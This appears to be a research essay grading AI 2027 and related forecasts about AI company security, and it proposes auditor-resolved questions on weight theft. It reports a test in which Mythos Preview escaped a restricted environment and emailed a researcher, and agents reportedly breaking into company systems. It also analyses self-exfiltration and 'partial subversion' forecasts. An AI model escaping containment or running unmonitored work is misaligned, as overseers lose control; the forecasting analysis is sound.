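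Having more traders doesn't help much if a market closes years from now. In January 2025, 59 traders in Manifold's *Will OpenAI allow near full access to the weights of their best-trained* put the chance that OpenAI would give an outside auditor nearly full access to its best model's weights by the end of 2030 at 60 per cent. By April 2026 the market had one more trader and the same price. Someone who then thought the true chance was 50 per cent could buy a No share for 0.40 that was worth 0.50 to them, an expected gain of 25 per cent. Spread over more than four and a half years, that is about 5 per cent a year. They could expect the same 25 per cent in a month by trading on an equal error in a market that closes next month, so they would probably trade there instead. The creator of the OpenAI market also warns that it is subjective and tricky to resolve, so a trader whose forecast was right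 could still lose the bet.

### Two questions that an auditor could settle

None of these questions covers a security level. Such questions are rare because they are hard to resolve. The creator of a Manifold market on AI 2027's predictions, which had 61 traders in March 2026, accepts suggestions but avoids anything "impossible to resolve accurately", such as whether OpenAI has a secret model that helps with its research. A question about a company's true security level would have the same problem. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of proposed forecasting questions, suggests a "resolution council" that would make a subjective judgement when no public fact settles the matter. To judge security, the council would need access to the companies' records, which an auditor might have.

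Each of the two questions below covers one named company and events during 2028, when audits under Illinois law begin. The questions resolve at the end of 2030 to allow time for events to become public, since Ding's case became public nearly two years after his first upload.

| | Weights | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did anyone copy the weights of one of the company's closed models without permission in 2028? | Did anyone obtain one of the company's registered research methods without permission in 2028? |
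| What is protected | The three most capable models whose weights the company has not released, including copies held by contractors | Twenty unpublished methods on a sealed, dated list; the company picks ten and the auditor picks ten |
| What counts | Enough of the weights to run the model, even in compressed form, reach a machine outside the control of the company and its contractors | Someone without approved access learns enough to reproduce the method before its publication |
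| Yes | An independent auditor with access to the company's logs finds in a signed report that this probably happened, or a court finds that it did and the finding still stands at the end of 2030 | The same, if the auditor can match the court's description to a method on the list |
| No | The auditor investigated and did not find that it probably happened, and no court has found that it did | The same |
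| No verdict | Neither an auditor nor a court has reached a conclusion | The same |

The last row keeps missing evidence from counting as a No. Forecasters divide 100 per cent among the three outcomes, for example 5 for Yes, 35 for No and 60 for no verdict. Metaculus can also annul a question, as it did with the 2026 part of *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1 of* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023), a question that had 126 forecasters. But annulling the question whenever evidence is missing would hide useful information about how likely forecasters thought the company was to let anyone check. Neither drafted question requires the auditor or the court to identify the thief's government, which was the part of Ding's case that failed.

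For weights, the auditor might have technical evidence as well as logs. Banerjee suggests that a company could train a hidden response into its model. If a thief then released the model or sold access to it, the company could recognise it by testing for that response, and an auditor could repeat the test.

The weights question would still resolve No if a theft left no trace. If the auditor can find 60 per cent of thefts, a forecaster who puts the chance of a theft at 10 per cent should put the chance of Yes at only 6 per cent, even if an audit is certain to take place. The question also doesn't cover people who use a model without copying its weights, like the group that got into Claude Mythos Preview, or people who distil it. The think tank CNAS (2026) warns that once one Chinese developer has distilled a US model, others can distil the gains from that developer. The question could resolve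 No even if a company suffered heavy losses this way.

Secrets are harder to audit. An auditor can search messages and files, but not the memory of a researcher who has moved to a competitor. If the competitor then uses the same method, its own staff may have discovered it independently. The auditor would also miss any valuable method that isn't on the list, and the list itself would be worth stealing because it describes twenty of the company's best ideas. With twenty methods on the list, the question could often resolve Yes even if each method has only a small chance of getting out. The auditor should also publish how many methods got out, to distinguish a company that lost one from a company that lost fifteen.

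A No on either question doesn't establish one of Dean's levels. A company that can stop only half of top-priority operations has an even chance of getting through a year with one such operation, and is certain to get through a year in which nobody tries. To infer a level from the result, the auditor would also have to estimate how many serious attempts the company faced and who made them.

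## How past security predictions have fared

Several people have graded AI 2027 and similar predictions against public evidence. They could check forecasts of benchmark scores and revenue much more easily than forecasts of security levels or the number of spies on staff, because companies publish the first two but not the security information. Auditors may one day settle the security forecasts.

### What the AI 2027 team graded

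AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with events up to the end of 2025. For each quantitative prediction, the team estimated how fast actual progress had been relative to the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted.

Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. To keep them from dominating, the team combined the results within each category before combining the categories, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. If the team had counted all 15 predictions equally, the mean would have been 75 per cent and the median 84 per cent.

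The post doesn't mention WSL or SSL. It follows the scenario's story, which includes little about security before 2026, although Dean's supplement has figures for December 2025. Its most relevant comment is that AI seemed very good at helping people hack, but it was unclear how well AI could hack alone. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview was finding and exploiting software flaws by itself.

The 65 per cent figure may not apply to security, which depends on what companies decide to do, and there is no particular reason for those decisions to keep pace with benchmarks. If security had also moved at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace since April 2025, December 2026 would match the scenario's May 2026. A straight line between Dean's figures would then put the leading US company's weight security at 2.95, which he would round down to 2 instead of the 3 he forecast.

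Dean expected US companies to tighten security in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up their research. That speedup was behind schedule in the February grading, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how large the speedup was in early 2025. OpenAI did tighten its security in 2026, but after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. If Dean's figure for December 2026 turns out to be right, it may be right for a reason he didn't expect, which would make it weaker support for his 2027 figures.

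Another review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found in autumn 2025 that the predictions for mid-2025 were "substantially vindicated" and that progress was about one month behind the scenario. The scenario was only six months old, so a one-month delay meant a pace of 83 per cent, while a pace of 65 per cent would have meant a two-month delay. By December 2027, the delay would grow to about five months at the faster pace and 11 months at the slower one.

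### Matching events to a story

By April 2026, an independent tracker of 53 predictions from AI 2027 listed 27 (51 per cent) as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. It gave no clear verdict on the other 22. Of the 31 predictions with a clear verdict, 87 per cent were confirmed, ahead or on track.

The tracker's creator concluded that the scenario's risks were arriving before its capabilities. The main example was Mythos Preview, which reached a level of hacking skill about a year before the scenario predicted a model would. But hacking is itself a capability, so the pattern depends partly on whether a prediction is classed as a risk or a capability. The example also doesn't show how well companies protect their own weights.

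FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) also found that, a year later, many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality. FutureSearch is a forecasting company that contributed to AI 2027's timelines and was more sceptical than the AI 2027 team. The update cited Mythos Preview's hacking ability, which had emerged as a side effect of better coding, and Anthropic's decision to restrict the model.

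Some of the parallels are loose. In May 2027 of the scenario, the leading company sidelines employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compared this with a government's action against a company, the US defence secretary's designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms. A judge later blocked the designation. A long story contains so many details that a reader can find loose resemblances to almost any year. FutureSearch acknowledges this problem and says it can't measure how many of the details were right.

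The dispute with Anthropic is evidence against part of the scenario's account of security. Dean expects the government to help the leading company protect its models. A company that the Pentagon has tried to exclude from federal contracts is less likely to get that help, or to want it. OpenAI accepted the terms and expanded its work for the Pentagon, so it could still get the help Dean expects.

FutureSearch saw little sign of China in the year's events and took this as evidence against China having a major role, though it acknowledged that Chinese activity might be unknown. This can't count against the scenario's central theft, which isn't set to happen until February 2027.

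### "Lock Down the Labs"

In June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay *Situational Awareness*, in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In the section "Lock Down the Labs", he argued that the United States had to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets, which he considered American AI's most valuable assets, to keep its lead over China.

Reviewers have checked other parts of the essay more closely than its security predictions. An audit in June 2025 checked its figures for growth in computing power and algorithms. An evaluation in March 2026, which AI models largely researched and wrote, was broader but at first included little about the competition with China. A scorecard from mid-2026 graded eight predictions: three were on track, one was wrong, two were open and two were too early to judge. None was about whether companies had secured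 their models or whether China had stolen anything. The scorecard's creator admitted that grading favours the most concrete claims, which may not be the most important ones.

In the discussion of the March evaluation, one reader said that China had not carried out a state-sponsored cyberattack to steal weights or secrets. Another doubted that we should expect enough evidence about espionage by now. The second view is more convincing because a theft can easily stay hidden for two years.

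The prediction that the scorecard marked as wrong does bear on security. Aschenbrenner expected open models to fade and secret methods to give the United States a durable advantage. Instead, the scorecard found open Chinese models about three to six months behind the best closed ones. If a rival can download a nearly equivalent model a few months later, locking down the original buys time but doesn't deny the rival the capability. (Another reader objected that this still leaves a meaningful gap, and that investors clearly believe in it.)

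The scorecard marks Aschenbrenner's prediction about open models as wrong, but it doesn't show how those models got so close. If their developers worked it out themselves, secrecy mattered less than he thought. If they did it mainly by distilling American models, as US companies allege, the lead disappeared partly because the companies failed to protect it, which would support his warning about security.

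### AI 2027's security figures, line by line

None of these reviews grades Dean's security figures, so the table below grades them using the public evidence available in early December 2026. "Unobservable" means this evidence doesn't show whether the figure is right.

| Forecast | December 2025 | December 2026 | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US company, weight security | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2025: supported; 2026: unobservable | Expert estimates fit the 2025 figure; defences against insiders in 2026 are unknown |
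| Leading Chinese company, weight security | 1.2 | 3.4 | 2025: unobservable; 2026: contradicted, for now | Leading Chinese developers publish their weights |
| US company, security for secrets | 2.0 | 2.4 | Unobservable | Nobody has measured what a thief could learn |
| Chinese company, security for secrets | 0.8 | 1.5 | Unobservable | Same, though low levels are plausible |
| US staff with access to secrets | 1,500 | 2,000 | Unobservable | Companies don't publish access lists |
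| Chinese staff with access | 1,000 | 400 | Unobservable | Same |
| Compromised US staff | 10 | 20 | Unobservable | Successful spies stay hidden |
| Compromised Chinese staff | 10 | 3 | Unobservable | Same |
| Slowdown of US research through sabotage | Under 1% | 1% | Unobservable | Too small to measure |
| Slowdown of Chinese research | Under 1% | 2% | Unobservable | Same |
| Chance that the best US AI can copy itself out | Under 1% | Under 1% | Unobservable | No known case, but this can't confirm so low a figure |
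| Same for the best Chinese AI | Under 1% | Under 1% | Unobservable | Same |

Of the 24 figures, one is supported, one is contradicted and 22 are unobservable.

The evidence only roughly supports Dean's figure of 2.7 for the security of model weights at US companies. Seven months before December 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were still working towards SL3. That fits level 2, to which Dean rounds 2.7, but can't confirm the exact figure. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also fits level 2, because it excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, and Dean thought insiders were what kept US companies at that level.

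The evidence on the prediction for December 2026 is mixed. Dean considers fast connections out of data centres the main challenge of WSL3, and OpenAI's isolated training clusters address that challenge. But outsiders don't know whether a bribed engineer could still get the model weights out.

It is also unclear which company we should check the predictions against. In AI 2027, the leading company, OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its US competitors, but AI Futures Project put the real lead at zero to two months. A reader objected that the team hadn't said who was ahead. This hardly matters for benchmark predictions, because we can use the best score from any company. But the security predictions describe a single company, so we can't check them against a combination of one company's isolated network and another's staff vetting.

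**Weights, China.** Dean's forecast of 3.4 for December 2026 depends on the merger of Chinese AI companies he expected to begin mid-year. In June, *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers of capable open-weight systems. The same month, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that one open model, GLM-5.2, could match the agentic abilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Anyone can copy published weights, so they have no security level.

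This grade could change because both sources date from the month when the merger was only due to begin, and a Chinese company may have a better, unpublished model behind strong defences. The figure of 1.2 for December 2025 is close enough to zero that unpublished models could easily account for it.

To test these figures on secrets, someone would have to try to extract the month's best ideas from a company and measure how much got out. Anthropic's decision in July 2026 to guarantee fewer employees access to its full Risk Reports points towards tighter control, but those reports cover risks, not research methods. Chinese developers who publish a model's weights reveal its architecture but may keep its training method secret.

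Dean's figures for staff with access at the Chinese company don't match his text. He writes that companies in both countries will expand their teams through 2026 and then cut them sharply, but his table shows the Chinese company already down from 1,000 people with access to 400 by December 2026. Even someone who obtained the company's access list would need to know whether to grade the text or the table.

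**Compromised staff.** If the leading US company has 20 spies, as Dean forecasts, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being publicly exposed within a year, the chance that none is exposed is 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent. A year without an exposure would then be only weak evidence against the forecast. If each spy's chance of exposure were 20 per cent, the chance of no exposures would be about 1 per cent, and a year without one would be strong evidence against the forecast. We don't know which assumption is closer to the truth.

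Dean includes only people who are leaking to the other side, so even an exposed thief might not count if no link to a government can be proved. Such a link can be hard to prove, as it was in Linwei Ding's case.

Dean measures sabotage by how much it reduces the speedup that AI gives the other side's research. For the Chinese company in December 2026, the forecast speedup is 1.5 times, and a 2 per cent slowdown from sabotage means it would otherwise have been 1.53 times. Nobody can measure the speedup that precisely. The February grading cites both a controlled trial by METR, in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools, and a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, whose median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed.

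Dean's example of how to read these figures also conflicts with his table. In the example, China slows US research in August 2027 from 27.78 times normal speed to 25 times, a reduction of 10 per cent. The table gives 3 per cent for that slowdown and 10 per cent for the United States slowing China.

**Self-exfiltration.** In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers told Mythos Preview to try to break out of a restricted environment. FutureSearch reports that it combined four flaws, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. It did not copy itself, and there is no known case of OpenAI's agents doing so in July. This is consistent with Dean's forecast of under 1 per cent, but also with much higher figures. If the true chance had been 20 per cent, there would still have been an 80 per cent chance of seeing no self-exfiltration.

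A related forecast may already have failed, depending on which of its two definitions is used. Dean gave the best US AI a 1 per cent chance in December 2026 of "partial subversion", meaning control of enough computing power to run unmonitored work. In his summary, he counts this if people either don't know about it or can't regain control without shutting the computers down. Later in the supplement, he counts it only if they can't regain control. OpenAI's agents reportedly got into the company's own systems in July. If they could run work there unnoticed, the event meets the first definition but probably not the second. Dean's 1 per cent would then get a Brier score of 0.98 under the first definition and 0.0001 under the second.

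A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong raised a similar problem about safe behaviour, writing that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned "until something goes properly wrong". The problem may be worse for security, because a serious failure can go undetected. People can then grade mostly the forecasts that fail in public. A list of graded security forecasts will therefore tend to make companies look less secure than they are if it leaves out quiet successes, or more secure if it counts undetected thefts as successes.

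### How well forecasters predict cyber events

One of the few scored tests of cyber forecasting is a survey that the website AI Digest ran at the end of 2024, in which 421 people predicted several AI developments for 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the group as mostly junior. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The survey recruited respondents mainly through social media and a newsletter, so they don't represent security experts, or even AI researchers in general.

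| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

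The hacking forecast was the furthest off. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 percentage points on Cybench, and the actual gain was 47. Dean's forecast of an 80 per cent score was much closer, though he published it a few months later and could use newer results.

Based on a few dozen respondents' explanations, Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the error. Some people hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny, but the companies reported them anyway. This doesn't show that companies are equally open about break-ins, because disclosing a break-in doesn't help them market a model the way reporting a high score does.

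The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. These questions had yes-or-no answers, so we can calculate Brier scores for the median forecasts.

| Would OpenAI raise its risk rating in 2025? | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
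| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |

The average score is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent every time. Three questions are far too few to call the forecasters unskilled, and the biological question accounts for most of the bad result. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no result because OpenAI removed that category. The forecasters were also predicting how OpenAI would judge its own models, which is quite different from predicting whether a thief will get past a company's security.

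The State of AI Report has a longer record. This annual review makes about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it graded 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Its hit rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if partly correct predictions get half credit. The report grades itself, and its hit rate depends on how bold the predictions were, since someone who predicts only safe things can easily beat 48 per cent without being a better forecaster.

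Neither record covers break-ins at named companies, which are rare and so make forecasts harder to score. Suppose a company has a 5 per cent chance each year of a publicly confirmed theft, and one forecaster says 5 per cent while another says 10. Their expected Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.05, so close that it would take about 300 independent questions to show reliably that the first forecaster is better. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, so yearly questions about them would take decades to reach that number. The Metaculus question on OPT-175B, which resolved No, provides only one data point.

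### Do errors about AI carry over to defence?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys experts and successful forecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. The Cybench error was in the same direction. Someone with an SL5 date from such experts might be tempted to move it earlier.

However, faster AI progress helps both attackers and defenders, so an expert who underestimates AI progress may predict SL5 too late or too early. The finding is better evidence about when companies will need SL5, because if experts expect dangerous capabilities too late, companies have less time to prepare than those experts think.

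Forecasts of defence also depend on politics, where respondents to the AI Digest survey made the opposite error. They expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the actual share was about 0.6 per cent. If people who follow AI closely tend to overestimate how worried everyone else is, they may also expect governments to act on AI security sooner than they will. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* did expect restrictions to come late. They argued that companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of state action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than what researchers publish.

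An older AI forecast shows how much one weak estimate can matter. The researcher Ajeya Cotra built a detailed model of when transformative AI would arrive. In a retrospective, quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of the February grading, Scott Alexander found that her estimates of spending and the price of computing power had held up well. But she had assumed algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, and Alexander put the real figure at 200 per cent. She had based her estimate mainly on one paper about an easy image-recognition task, and had said it was the part she was least sure of.

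Dean's estimate of 12 months to reach WSL5 is a similar weak point, because it comes from a single poll answer. If the correct figure is 36 months, the predicted date moves by two years, even if the figures for file sizes and hacking ability are accurate.
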